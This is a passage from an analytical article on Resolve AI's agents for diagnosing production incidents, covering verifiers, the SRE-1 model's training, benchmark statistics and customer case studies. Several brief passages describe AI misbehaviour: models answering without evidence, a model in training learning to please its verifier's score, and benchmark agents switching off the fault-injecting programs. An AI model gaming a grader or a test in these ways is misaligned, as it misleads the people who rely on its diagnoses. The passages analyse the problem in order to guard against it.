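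### Evidence, verification and the answer

An investigator that finds support for a hypothesis still has to prove it. Xanthos described the rules in VentureBeat's *Resolve AI says the AI coding boom is breaking production systems*. The investigator must cite every piece of evidence it relies on and lay out the full causal chain from root cause to symptom, and other agents then try to disprove it by finding gaps. For the shop, the chain would look like this:

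```
an engineer changes the setting from 50 connections to 10
 > payments can serve 67 requests a second but receives 120
 > the other 53 wait in line for a connection
 > the calling services give up after 5 seconds
 > alerts fire in checkout, subscriptions and refunds
```

A verifier can test each step. The toughest test here is whether the numbers match. If 53 of every 120 requests fail, the failure rate should be 44%, and checkout's metric does show 44%. If it had shown 90%, something else would have been wrong too. The verifier should also look for other explanations of the first step. The database could have closed 40 connections itself, for example because someone lowered its own limit, so the verifier checks that limit and finds it unchanged.

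The product page shows a sample result of this type. A tool that updates the structure of a database had skipped two updates weeks earlier because their timestamps were out of order. The database lacked a column and a table that newer code needed, so five services reported errors. Each step in the result has a time and a reference to a code change, a trace or a log. Engineers who doubt a step can open the query behind it and run it again in the Workbench, the shared screen that Resolve AI introduced in May 2026. Rerunning queries gives customers a much better check than any description of how the verifiers work.

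Xanthos acknowledged to VentureBeat that language models tend to answer even when they lack evidence. When the agents can't prove a cause, he said, the system reports that, shows what they found and suggests three or four ways to continue. Suppose the shop didn't record how many connections were open. The agents could still reject the first two hypotheses and report that requests get stuck inside payments before they reach the database. The engineer still wouldn't have a root cause, but wouldn't have had to read through the checkout release.

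Resolve AI's *Migrating from the MCP beta* documents a command that retrieves an investigation's status, root-cause reports and theories, so customers can see which explanations the agents considered. Only tests against known causes can show whether the verifiers catch most of the wrong explanations.

### When the map is wrong

A missing edge in the map mostly slows the investigation. Suppose subscriptions and refunds reach payments through a fixed address, so the map shows only checkout calling payments. The three alerts then look like separate incidents, and the agents may overlook that they coincided, which ruled out the checkout release as the cause. But the logs of all three services record timed-out calls to payments, so an agent that reads them can restore the missing edges.

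An outdated map is also only a minor problem. If the shop keeps the connection setting in Kubernetes and the Satellite last read it at 13:58, the map could show 50 connections until 14:08, but an agent that counts the open connections directly will find ten.

A wrong edge is more dangerous because it can make a true hypothesis look false. Suppose the shop moved its payment records to a new database last month, but the map still links payments to the old one, which now serves only monthly reports. The investigator checks the old database, finds a steady number of connections and rejects the correct explanation. A verifier that uses the same map will query the same database and agree. The verifier can catch faulty reasoning because it had no part in the investigation, but it can't catch an error in the data both agents rely on unless it checks that data another way, such as by reading the database's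 address from the current settings for payments.

### Three designs in two years

The group of agents is the company's third design. In *Failures That Led to 2x Agent Accuracy Improvement* (June 2026), Karis explains what went wrong with the first two.

In early 2024, language models could not reliably make twenty tool calls in a row. They dropped calls, lost track of earlier results or produced badly formatted output. Resolve AI therefore wrote a fixed workflow in which each stage gave the model one narrow job: classify the alert, gather evidence, write a query, extract the useful facts or rank the hypotheses. Ordinary software repaired the formatting between stages. This worked reasonably well for common failures. When a failure didn't fit the workflow, the system followed it anyway and produced a report that looked complete but missed the cause. This was a serious weakness because, as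 Karis notes, rare incidents tend to be the most severe.

By mid-2025 the models had improved enough for a single agent to run the whole investigation. It received the alert, consulted the knowledge graph and chose each query from the results so far, handing only small, bounded tasks to helpers. Karis reports large gains in accuracy and a surge in customers. Then three new problems appeared, and the third design has a remedy for each:

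- One agent had to carry all the evidence, so the company divided it among several investigators.
- The agent that reached a conclusion also judged it, so the company added separate verifiers.
- An investigation belonged to a single session, so the company moved the evidence into a shared store that other agents and engineers can use, including later on.

The first problem comes from the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Even within that limit, the model's attention to earlier text weakens as more arrives, which Resolve AI calls recency bias. Yet in the company's own experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 still followed instructions from more than 200,000 tokens (word fragments) earlier, so newer models may need the division of labour less. But Karis writes that a bigger model does not solve the problem. He may be right, since following an earlier instruction is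 easier than weighing a hundred pieces of conflicting evidence.

The case for a separate verifier depends less on context length. The single agent often produced explanations that were consistent but wrong, and Karis writes that these made the old system look better in informal reviews than it was. The company says the new design more than doubled accuracy on its internal tests, and Karis credits the verifiers with most of the improvement. His explanation is plausible, but the design introduced parallel investigators, verifiers and shared evidence together. He doesn't report a test without the verifiers, so the published result doesn't show how much they contributed.

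All three designs had to work quickly. Karis aims for a first finding within a couple of minutes and a root cause within a few more. Coordinating several agents takes time, but he says they make up for it by working in parallel. The company switched designs only when its tests showed that the new one did better, and it kept the scripted workflow longer than its engineers liked.

### How Datadog's agent compares

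Datadog, one of the largest sellers of observability tools, has published a similar account of its own agent, Bits AI SRE. Datadog says the agent starts by reading the alert's message, any linked runbooks and past investigations of the same alert. It then forms several hypotheses and tests each with targeted queries. If the evidence supports a hypothesis, the agent breaks it down into more specific ones and tests those. It abandons hypotheses that fail.

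In *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team*, Shan and Ratchford describe an early version of the agent that ran many queries at once and used a language model to summarise the results. In one incident, a service fell behind on messages from Kafka, a widely used message queue, because it had become slow to record which messages it had finished. One of the agent's 12 queries found this, but others found alarming errors in another service, and the summary wrongly gave those as the cause. The newer version looks only at data relevant to the hypothesis it is testing, and it identifies the correct cause in this case.

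Datadog and Resolve AI both found that putting more evidence in a single context made the diagnosis worse. Because the two competitors reached this conclusion separately, it is better supported than if only one had reported it.

Shan and Ratchford also show why an agent should not stop at the first correct answer. In another incident, a program kept crashing because it ran out of memory. The early version of the agent reported that and stopped. The newer one found that unusually large messages had filled the memory, then looked for why the program handled them badly. An engineer with only the first answer might have added memory without fixing the cause of the crashes. In the shop example, "payments ran out of connections" would also be true, but it would not explain why that happened.

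Resolve AI and Datadog differ most clearly in how their agents check findings. Datadog describes an agent that tests each branch as it goes, while Resolve AI gives the final check to an agent that took no part in the investigation. Resolve AI also emphasises its ability to search tools from many vendors, including Datadog's. This matters most to companies whose telemetry is scattered, and much less to those that already keep nearly everything in Datadog. Datadog's post is the more useful of the two in one respect, because it shows specific incidents that the old version of its agent got wrong and explains why.

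### Watching releases before an alert

In May 2026 Resolve AI added background agents, which can start without an alert: on a schedule, after an event such as a release, or when someone messages them. They keep their files and unfinished tasks between runs. Customers can use them for morning reports, shift handovers and answering colleagues' questions, but watching releases is the use most directly related to outages.

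Most companies check a fixed set of metrics during a release. Smith, in *Run your daily engineering tasks in prod with agents*, describes an agent that instead reads what changed and decides what to watch. If a release alters a database query, for instance, the agent watches that query. It runs its checks five and fifteen minutes after the release and posts the results in the team's channel. Krovvidi, in *Proactively run production tasks with background agents*, adds that the agent compares the results with the service's normal behaviour, so engineers can undo a bad release while it is still easy to do so.

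Justin Smith, a founding engineer at Resolve AI, demonstrated the agent at a conference using an invented application. The agent identified a release that affected checkout and currency conversion, and listed what to monitor. Smith also described agents that return to a release after an hour or three days, but he did not demonstrate those later checks, according to AI Engineer's *Always-on agents run production without the on-call tax* (2026). He asked an agent to shorten its future reports but moved on before it had finished the update.

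Such an agent could have noticed the settings change at 14:00, while the engineers did not find it until 14:40. It would not have saved the shop much time on detection, because its first check would have come at 14:05, a minute after the alerts. All of this assumes someone had told the agent to watch settings as well as releases, because the shop's edit was not a release.

Problems that develop slowly need longer monitoring. In a sample conversation on the product page, a release goes out at 10:14. The service's slowest requests take about 142 milliseconds until noon, then climb to 387. Checks five and fifteen minutes after the release would have found nothing. The user then asks for an agent that raises an alarm if response times worsen by more than 25% within two hours of any release. In this incident, the new agent would have had 14 minutes to detect the problem before its monitoring ended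 at 12:14.

### Giving coding agents a view of production

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can write and edit software, but they normally can't see how it behaves once users depend on it. On 1 September 2026, Resolve AI released a plugin that connects these three agents to its system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving AI agents access to outside tools. Resolve AI's *AI assistant plugins* explains how to install the plugin and what a coding agent can request.

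During an incident, an engineer can open a running investigation from her coding tool. Resolve AI's *Plugins & MCP* lists a command for sending the agents a finding or a hypothesis. This helps when she has information they lack, but she can also mislead them if she is wrong. For example, at 14:10 the shop's engineer would have told them to look at the checkout release. Sidhu, Khandelwal and Sahota explain in the announcement that once the agents have a root cause, the coding agent can write the repair and submit it as a pull request, a proposed change that a person must approve.

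The plugin may be more valuable before a change, when a coding agent can use it to check a service's traffic, open alerts, recent releases and normal error rate. At 13:59 all of these would have looked healthy for payments, and the engineer tidying up the settings would have seen no reason to stop. To prevent the outage, she or her coding agent would have had to check how many of the 50 connections were in use. About 18 were, too many for the new limit of 10.

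## Training a specialised model

Resolve AI can run its agents on general models such as Anthropic's Claude, but its competitors can use them too. The company intended part of the February funding for custom models. In April, Xanthos said that general models were not enough for production work, and the company set up Resolve AI Labs to address their shortcomings.

### Why general models might fall short

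In the April announcement, Xanthos gave several reasons for training a specialised model. The evidence in an incident is scattered across telemetry that exists only inside the customer's systems, so a general model has probably seen little like it in training. Investigations are also long, the systems keep changing, and mistakes are serious enough that the model must be very accurate.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from errors completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Real agents can notice an error and go back, so they fail less often than this, but a small improvement in accuracy per step still matters a lot in a long investigation.

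The point about hidden data is weaker, because a specialised model wasn't trained on a new customer's systems either. It can learn practices that apply across customers, such as giving less weight to a metric that is always noisy. But it needs the same connections and map as a general model to identify that the payments service depends on a particular database.

Dhruv Mahajan, who leads the lab, focuses more on cost and speed. In Resolve AI's *Leading the cost and accuracy curve for production investigation*, he argues that an investigation takes so many tool calls that a large model becomes slow and expensive. According to SiliconANGLE's *Custom model training is bringing enterprise AI from experimentation to production* (2026), Xanthos thinks general models are usually best for generic uses, but that a specialised one can be both faster and more accurate on a specific task.

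Mahajan came from Meta, where he led post-training for the Llama models. Post-training takes a model that has already learned from a huge body of text and teaches it to do particular tasks. Others on the founding team came from Meta Superintelligence Labs and Google DeepMind, according to Resolve AI. The lab's job is to train models for production work, build verifier models that judge investigations, and create simulated or replayed incidents for practice.

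### What Resolve AI has published about SRE-1

The lab has introduced a model, SRE-1, described in Resolve AI's *ResolveAI Labs*. It has 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output, and the company trained it by reinforcement learning to find the root cause of production alerts. The company writes that on 49 difficult live cases, SRE-1's configurations "dominate the Pareto frontier of pass rate against cost".

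A model with 27 billion parameters is small. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 54 gigabytes, which fits on one large data-centre GPU. The open model Kimi K3 is about a hundred times as large, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

Resolve AI has not disclosed SRE-1's base model, the incidents used in training, the scoring method or the tools the model could use. It also has not published the pass rates, the costs or the names of the rival models. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) gives many of these details for another model of the same size. RadixArk trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B on 1,200 selected tasks for 18 days, using 144 GPUs. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a hard test of long tasks, rose from 5.6% to 12.0%, and six other scores rose by 0.4 to 4 points.

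RadixArk's run comes to about 62,000 GPU-hours, or a little under $200,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. If training SRE-1 took a similar amount of computing, that was a minor expense for a company that had raised roughly $200 million. Good training incidents and a reliable way to score attempts at them were probably harder to get.

### An attempt, a score and an update

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The shop's connection-pool incident could serve as one training case if someone had recorded its telemetry and changes, so that the model could query them as though it were 14:04 again. The training would then go roughly as follows:

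1. The model investigates the incident eight times. Its choices are partly random, so the attempts differ. One reads the checkout release and blames it, while another follows a trace into payments and finds the edited setting.
2. A grader scores each attempt. Suppose two attempts name the edited setting and get 1, and the other six get 0.
3. The training program compares each score with the average, here 0.25. The correct attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

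The program repeats this over many incidents. The comparison with a group average comes from GRPO, one of several algorithms that *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) mentions. Resolve AI hasn't said which algorithm it uses. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from an incident it always solves or never solves, because every score equals the average. The trainers therefore need plenty of incidents that the model solves only some of the time.

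The score also applies to the whole attempt, so a lucky guess reinforces the poor investigation that preceded it. To study how a small model gets from its analysis to its answer, Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, diagnose 80 incidents in a banking system eight times each. In all 640 attempts, the model considered several candidates and how the failure might have spread. Yet in 68% of them its answer departed from its own analysis of that spread, and in 76% it justified the answer by pointing to a large anomaly. Large anomalies were poor evidence, since the actual source of the failure had the largest one in only 8% of incidents, and one memory metric looked abnormal in 97% of the periods when nothing was wrong.

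To fix this, the researchers told the model how often each signal looks abnormal in normal operation. They also trained it on pairs of answers that shared the same opening analysis but reached different conclusions, so the training acted on the decision. The 4-billion-parameter model then got everything right in 48.7% of the banking incidents, against 18.5% for a specialised model more than three times its size. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to diagnose failures, although the researchers had injected the faults deliberately and knew their causes.

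### Scoring when nobody is sure of the cause

Software can often check answers in mathematics and programming automatically. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls training on such answers "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". According to OpenSRE, an open-source project for AI SRE agents, SWE-bench, a collection of programming problems, gave coding agents plentiful training data and clear feedback, but incident response still has no equivalent.

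Real incidents rarely have an agreed answer. Resolve AI acknowledges that engineers disagree about root causes and sometimes revise their written reviews months later. In the shop example, one engineer might blame the edit from 50 connections to 10, another the company-wide default of 10, and a third the lack of any alert for dropped requests. If the grader accepts only one of these answers, training will discourage the other two, though all three are defensible.

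Giving partial credit helps. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses a language model to score the root cause and the causal chain separately, and researchers can average the two scores. The root cause earns either 100 or 0. The causal chain earns up to 100, based on the share of its links that are correct and the share of the true links it includes. If the true chain has five links and an attempt lists four, three of them correct, those shares are 75% and 60%. The F1 score, which combines them, is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 ÷ (0.75 + 0.6), or about 67%. The attempt averages 83 if it also names the right root cause and 33 if it doesn't. The reward in *ORACL* (2026) penalises excessive guessing, since a model could otherwise earn credit by listing every service.

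A verifier model can score an investigation that has no answer key, but the model in training then learns to produce whatever the verifier scores highly. If the verifier favours long causal chains with many citations, the model will produce them whether or not they are true. To catch this, the trainers need some incidents whose causes are known for certain, which they can create by deliberately breaking a copy of a system. Simulating incidents this way also gets around the shortage of real data, since serious incidents are rare, logs expire and customers' data often can't leave their systems.

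But simulated faults can be easier than real ones. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that passed 76.2% of 105 simulated diagnoses, in a median of 14.6 seconds, without any language-model agent. The program gathered evidence and had a tool called Jev choose from a set of possible answers. In a real incident, the root cause may not be among the options. Replaying a real incident avoids that problem, but a replay can only return data that someone saved. If the shop had not saved its connection counts, a model that queried them might score no better than one that did not.

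### What 49 cases can show

One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both pass rate and cost, and better on one of them. The Pareto frontier consists of the configurations that no other one dominates. Here is an invented example:

| Configuration | Cases passed | Pass rate | Cost per case | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, one attempt | 22 of 49 | 45% | $0.20 | Yes |
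| Small model, five attempts | 27 of 49 | 55% | $1.10 | Yes |
| General model A | 24 of 49 | 49% | $2.50 | No |
| General model B | 29 of 49 | 59% | $6.00 | Yes |

Running the small model five times passes more cases than general model A and costs less, so model A is off the frontier. General model B stays on it because it passes more cases than any other option.

Strictly speaking, a configuration can't dominate a frontier that it belongs to. Resolve AI may mean that its configurations beat every rival on both measures, in which case they also had the highest pass rate. Or it may mean that they make up most of the frontier, as the small model does in the table, while a general model remains the most accurate. Only the first meaning would support Xanthos's claim about accuracy.

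The sample is also small, at 49 cases, so each case changes the pass rate by about two percentage points. The 95% margin of error for a pass rate *p* on *n* cases is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), which is 14 points for a 50% pass rate on 49 cases. A system that passes half the cases could therefore have a true rate from about 36% to 64%. It would take about 385 cases to reduce the margin to five points.

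Running every configuration on the same cases makes comparisons somewhat sharper, because only the cases on which two configurations differ count. In the table, the small model solves five more cases with five attempts than with one. That lead could come from nine cases solved only with five attempts and four solved only with one. Two equally good configurations that differed on 13 cases would still produce a gap at least that wide about 27% of the time. Differences in cost are much easier to establish, so the claim that SRE-1 is cheap is probably safer than any claim that it is more accurate.

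Resolve AI hasn't explained how it chose the cases, which could also affect the results. If it called a case "difficult" because a general model had failed it, the test would be biased against that model. If the cases came from customers whose earlier incidents were in the training data, SRE-1 would have an advantage it might not have with a new customer.

### General models keep improving

Resolve AI's own tests are fairly strong evidence in favour of general models. In February 2026 the company replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 in its agents and saw a 5–10% gain on all its benchmarks, without training anything. It didn't say whether these were percentage points, so a 10% gain from a pass rate of 50% could mean 55% or 60%. The new model was also more thorough, so tasks took 40% longer and the engineers had to rework their prompts.

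The company then tried Sonnet 4.6. Resolve AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* reports that the model came close to Opus 4.6 on the hardest investigations at a fraction of the cost. It beat Opus 4.5 by about 10% but was 20% slower with extended reasoning turned off, and beat it by 20% but was 40% slower with a lot of reasoning. These figures would put Sonnet 4.6 level with or ahead of Opus 4.6, which beat Opus 4.5 by only 5–10%, but the two tests probably used different cases or settings, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

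Those models are now several generations old. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 65.5% on APEX-SWE, a software test that includes observability tasks, while Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives margins of error of about six points for both scores, so the improvement is real. Resolve AI has not published a comparison of SRE-1 with any named model.

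Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, finds Claude, a general model, excellent at reading logs but still prone to confuse correlation with causation (Palcuie (2026), in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*). General models also did poorly in tests by Lee and colleagues, where Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each fully solved under 11% of incidents across three datasets. However, both had to answer from a fixed summary of the telemetry and could not run queries, so the result is weak evidence of how they would perform as agents.

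Specialised models in neighbouring fields have done best on work that resembles their training:

- CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* reports that a specially trained 30-billion-parameter model beat much larger general models at sorting Windows security detections, a narrow and repetitive task.
- Cognition trained a bug finder that matched Opus 4.6 on familiar kinds of cases but stayed well behind on unfamiliar ones.
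- Cognition's larger coding model, SWE-2, came within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on one coding test at 64% lower cost. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 27.3%, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

This is a concern for Resolve AI, because every new customer's systems are partly unfamiliar and the worst incidents tend to be unusual. The problem may be manageable, since Lee and colleagues' model, trained only on the bank, beat a larger specialised model on three other systems once it had a profile of how each one normally behaved.

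The company has also been somewhat inconsistent about what matters most. When it introduced the lab, it wrote that the necessary reasoning has to be trained into a model. In July, a summary of a post by Xanthos on Resolve AI's blog instead emphasised the agent architecture around the model. The doubled accuracy of the redesigned agents favours the July view, since those agents can use rented models.

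### What a cheaper diagnosis is worth

SRE-1's main advantage may be its cost. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), a public test of incident diagnosis, gives prices and scores for a similar choice between models. Gemma 4 31B, an open model only slightly larger than SRE-1, scored 37% at $0.14 per task. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47% at $5.38. If the scores are treated as the share of correct diagnoses, 100 investigations cost $524 more with Opus than with Gemma and produce ten more correct diagnoses, or about $52 for each extra one.

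With 44% of the shop's payments failing, $52 is a negligible expense, and the engineer should use the more accurate model. Cost matters more for routine alerts. At these prices, investigating all of Zscaler's 150,000 monthly alerts would cost about $807,000 with Opus and $21,000 with Gemma. Most alerts need only a quick triage, so neither bill is realistic, but the ratio explains why a vendor would want a small model for most of the work and a large one for the hardest incidents.

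Much of the saving would go to Resolve AI. Mahajan says the company charges for completed work, not for computing, so cheaper investigations raise its profit margin unless it cuts prices. The saving also has to pay for the research. If the lab cost $10 million a year (an invented figure) and SRE-1 saved $5.24 per investigation, Resolve AI would need about 1.9 million investigations a year to break even. If the general model's price halved, it would need about 3.9 million.

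Such price cuts are common. Ruby on Rails (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 cost about half as much as Fable 5 to run on its coding tasks. Dataconomy's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort)* lists Sonnet 4.6 at $3 per million input tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists Sonnet 5.5 at $2. Small models also get cheaper to run, but as prices fall, using one saves fewer dollars per investigation.

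A company can also run a small model on its own machines, an advantage that would remain even if prices fell. Lee and colleagues point out that many organisations restrict the sharing of operational data, which rules out sending it to an outside model. A bank with such rules might accept a somewhat less accurate model to keep its telemetry in-house. Resolve AI has not said whether customers can host SRE-1 themselves.

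## How accurate the diagnoses are

A bank that accepts a less accurate model to keep its data in-house needs to know how accurate the agents are to begin with, but Resolve AI has mostly published figures about speed. Its case studies of four large customers report how much time engineers saved, which doesn't show how often the agents' diagnoses were correct.

### What the customers report

| Customer | Reported gain | Incidents behind it | Compared with |
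|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | 72% less investigation time | Not given | "Half an hour or more" |
| DoorDash Ads | Up to 87% less time to root cause | One | An engineer who took two hours |
| DoorDash Ads | 40 minutes cut to under one | One | Engineers on the same alert |
| Zscaler | 75% less investigation time | Not given | Not given |
| Zscaler | Over 30% fewer engineers per incident | Not given | 20 to 30 engineers |
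| Salesforce | About 60% lower MTTR | "Hundreds of successful investigations" | "Hours" |

The figures for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase at least agree with each other. Resolve AI's *Making the Global Crypto Backbone More Resilient* reports a likely root cause in under ten minutes, and ten minutes is 72% less than about 36. The agents had no access to Coinbase's source code or runbooks, so they might do better with them. It is less clear where the test took place, because Resolve AI gives two versions of a quotation from Angelo Marletta, a Coinbase engineer. On its page for financial companies, he says the product found accurate root causes 72% faster "in production". On its product page, the quotation has 73% and "in a constrained environment", which sounds more like a trial.

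The best-known figure comes from a single incident at DoorDash's advertising business. According to Resolve AI's *Powering Uninterrupted Ads for DoorDash Advertisers* (2026), the agents correctly identified the root cause within 15 minutes, but the on-call engineer followed a different path and returned to their finding two hours later. Fifteen minutes is 87.5% less than two hours, but the agents did not shorten the outage because nobody acted on their finding when they produced it.

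The company values those 105 minutes at up to $200,000. This appears to be all of DoorDash's advertising revenue for the period, since $1 billion a year comes to about $1,900 a minute. The loss would be that large only if the outage stopped every ad and advertisers didn't spend the money later.

The cut from 40 minutes to one comes from another DoorDash alert, which engineers eventually traced to a single misconfigured campaign. On a marketing page, Resolve AI combines the two cases, drops the "up to" and writes that DoorDash Ads "cut investigation time from 40 minutes to under a minute", which a reader would take for an average. The DoorDash team's goal was to halve its MTTR, and the case study reports progress towards that goal without giving a number.

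Resolve AI has used the 75% figure for Zscaler to make three different claims. *Accelerating Zero-Trust Network Incident Response* applies it to investigation time and gives 15 minutes as a long-term goal for resolving many incidents. *How Zscaler Engineers Get to RCA in Minutes* (2026), the announcement of a February webinar, presents a drop in resolution time from 60 minutes to 15, also 75%, as already achieved. *How Zscaler engineers get to RCA in 15 minutes*, an invitation to the same webinar, promises to "help cut" resolution time by "up to 75%".

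These claims differ greatly in practice. In the shop, a 75% faster diagnosis would have cut the 60-minute outage to 37.5 minutes, not 15.

Zscaler may benefit more from using 30% fewer engineers per incident than from the speed. It has about 120 incidents a month. If each occupies 25 engineers for an hour, that is 3,000 hours of work a month, and the reduction would save 900 of them. This fits the case study's "thousands" of hours a year.

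Salesforce's numbers are harder to reconcile. Resolve AI's *From Hours to Minutes for the World's Leading CRM* (2026) reports that MTTR fell by about 60% but investigation time by only about 30%. Faster investigation can explain at most about a 30% drop in MTTR. The rest must have come from other phases, such as triage, which the case study reports became 70% faster, unless the figures cover different incidents. Salesforce's venture arm has also invested in Resolve AI, so Salesforce's praise is weaker evidence than praise from a customer with no shares.

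### Failed cases and control groups

None of the four case studies gives an error rate. "Hundreds of successful investigations" at Salesforce could mean 300 successes in 400 attempts, which would be impressive, or 300 in 1,000. Readers can't work out a success rate from the DoorDash story either. Engineers presumably ignore some findings that turn out to be wrong, but a vendor has little reason to write about those cases.

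The case studies also lack a control group of similar incidents that engineers handled without the agents. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the agents' effect from other changes, such as better dashboards or an easier few months. Zscaler has enough incidents for a proper test. It could have the agents investigate all 120 incidents in a month, hide the findings from engineers for a random half, and compare the two halves. In a similar test of security work, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) and Dropzone AI, which sells AI security agents, found that analysts with AI assistance were faster and more accurate than analysts working manually.

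Companies in this industry often use single incidents in their marketing. In Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026), an AI assistant took eight minutes to find a database query that was using up all the connections, and the on-call engineers took 28. The title describes this as "3.5x faster". Grafana Labs makes clear that it is describing one incident. The case shows that such a tool can be 20 minutes faster than engineers, but not how often it is faster.

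### Twice as accurate as what?

Resolve AI's one claim about accuracy itself is that the group of agents it introduced in May 2026 is more than twice as accurate as earlier versions of its platform. Xanthos told VentureBeat that the company tested this on hundreds of very hard cases it built to resemble failures at its large customers. The cases are not customer data, and no outside party has audited the result.

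A relative improvement in accuracy is hard to interpret without the actual rates. Accuracy doubles if it rises from 20% to 40%, but the agents still get 60 cases in 100 wrong, down from 80. It also doubles if it rises from 45% to 90%, which cuts wrong answers from 55 in 100 to 10. An engineer would have to check every diagnosis from the first system but could usually act on one from the second.

If accuracy more than doubled, as claimed, the older design must have scored below 50% on Resolve AI's own hard cases, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The DoorDash and Zscaler figures were public before the redesign, so those customers were presumably reporting large time savings from a system that failed more than half of those cases.

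A diagnosis can save engineers time without being fully right, and everyday incidents are easier than the test cases. Alex Danilychev, an engineering manager at DoorDash Ads, told Resolve AI that he wants the product to get engineers close to the root cause consistently and doesn't expect "a 'hole-in-one' every time". A test that scores only complete answers would miss this benefit, and figures for time saved wouldn't show how often the diagnoses are wrong.

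Resolve AI reports a similar ratio from DoorDash's evaluation, in which it was twice as accurate as "an alternative solution" that it doesn't name. This means the alternative was right at most half the time, while Resolve AI could have scored anything up to 100%.

### OpenRCA and the value of local knowledge

Public benchmarks report accuracy rates, mostly for general models and research agents. *OpenRCA*, one of the first, came out in 2025 and has 335 failures from three enterprise systems, with 68 gigabytes of telemetry. A model may have to name the faulty component, the reason for the fault and the time it began, to within a minute, and it fails the case if it gets any requested element wrong. In the shop example, a model asked for all three would score zero if it identified the connection setting in payments but dated the fault to the first alerts, at 14:04.

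In 2025, Claude 3.5 solved about 11% of the cases using an agent built for the task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 34.9%, according to LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*.

Better models are only part of the reason scores have risen. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) examines whether agents fail because they investigate badly or because they don't know the system. Every version of the agent used GPT-5.2 for reasoning and received the same unusual measurements, extracted in advance from each failure, so only the instructions differed.

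They then produced a set of rules about which patterns indicate which fault. A second agent received the correct answers for one installation of an online marketplace. It worked backwards from each answer to the evidence and wrote down what would have helped. The researchers tried these rules on a sister installation with the same structure:

| Rules given to the agent | Cases fully solved |
|---|---|
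| None | 14.1% |
| Written from a list of possible faults and measurements | 19.2% |
| Written by hand with an AI assistant | 24.4% |
| Worked out from past failures | 35.9% |

The best rules raised the number of solved cases from 11 to 28. Without a fixed five-step procedure in its instructions, the agent solved 22 cases instead of 11, though that difference was not statistically significant. RCAFlow, another cited system, scores between 34% and 47% on OpenRCA's three datasets, but 10% to 16% without its file of rules.

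This supports Resolve AI's approach, since its memory is supposed to collect this sort of knowledge. It also means the agents may be much less accurate in their first weeks with a customer than after a year of corrections. The rules did carry over to a new installation, but it had the same structure and types of fault, so a different company's systems would be a harder test.

OpenRCA checks only the answer, so a lucky guess gets full credit. Fang, Yang and colleagues therefore built a successor, OpenRCA 2.0, with 500 cases in which each step from cause to symptom is labeled. According to *DataTrace* (2026), they found that many correct answers were not properly grounded in the evidence. Traversal, a competitor of Resolve AI, argues in *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* that these benchmarks largely fail to measure the hardest parts of the work, such as separating causes from coincidences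 at scale.

### Faults in live systems

Two other benchmarks from 2025, AIOpsLab and IBM's ITBench, let agents query a running system instead of searching through files. Researchers deliberately break the system, then see whether the agent can find the fault. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out several shortcuts in these tests. Most of the test problems involve one fault in an otherwise healthy application. The agent can also find the programs that cause the faults and switch them off.

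SREGym has 90 problems and hides those programs. It also adds noise, meaning brief, harmless disturbances such as a copy of a service that crashes and restarts. A language model grades each diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, covering whether the agent found the right component, described the fault correctly and judged its extent. The agent needs seven points to pass. This grader agreed with a human expert 95% of the time on a sample of 100 diagnoses.

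| Agent and model | All problems, no noise | All problems, with noise | 13 new kinds of failure, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 38.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 25.6% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 33.3% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 15.4% |

Claude Code and Codex, which are ordinary coding agents, did better at diagnosis than Stratus, a research agent built for SRE. All three were fast. With noise, Claude Code took a little over five minutes on average and Codex under four. Without noise, both were right about three-quarters of the time on 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench, so these older tests have become fairly easy.

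Noise makes the diagnoses less accurate because the agents tend to pursue the first plausible anomaly. In several cases they found evidence of the true cause but discarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were investigating. The shop's engineer made a similar mistake when she spent 12 minutes on the checkout release.

The last column shows the new kinds of failure, which are the incidents a company would most want help with. In one problem, a server's disk returns occasional read errors. Claude Code and Stratus each tried it three times, and every time they blamed the application's own code and didn't propose checking the disk. In other problems, a system stays overloaded because every failed request triggers new attempts. The agents usually found what had started the overload, but none identified both of the conditions that kept it going.

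### Right answers without enough evidence

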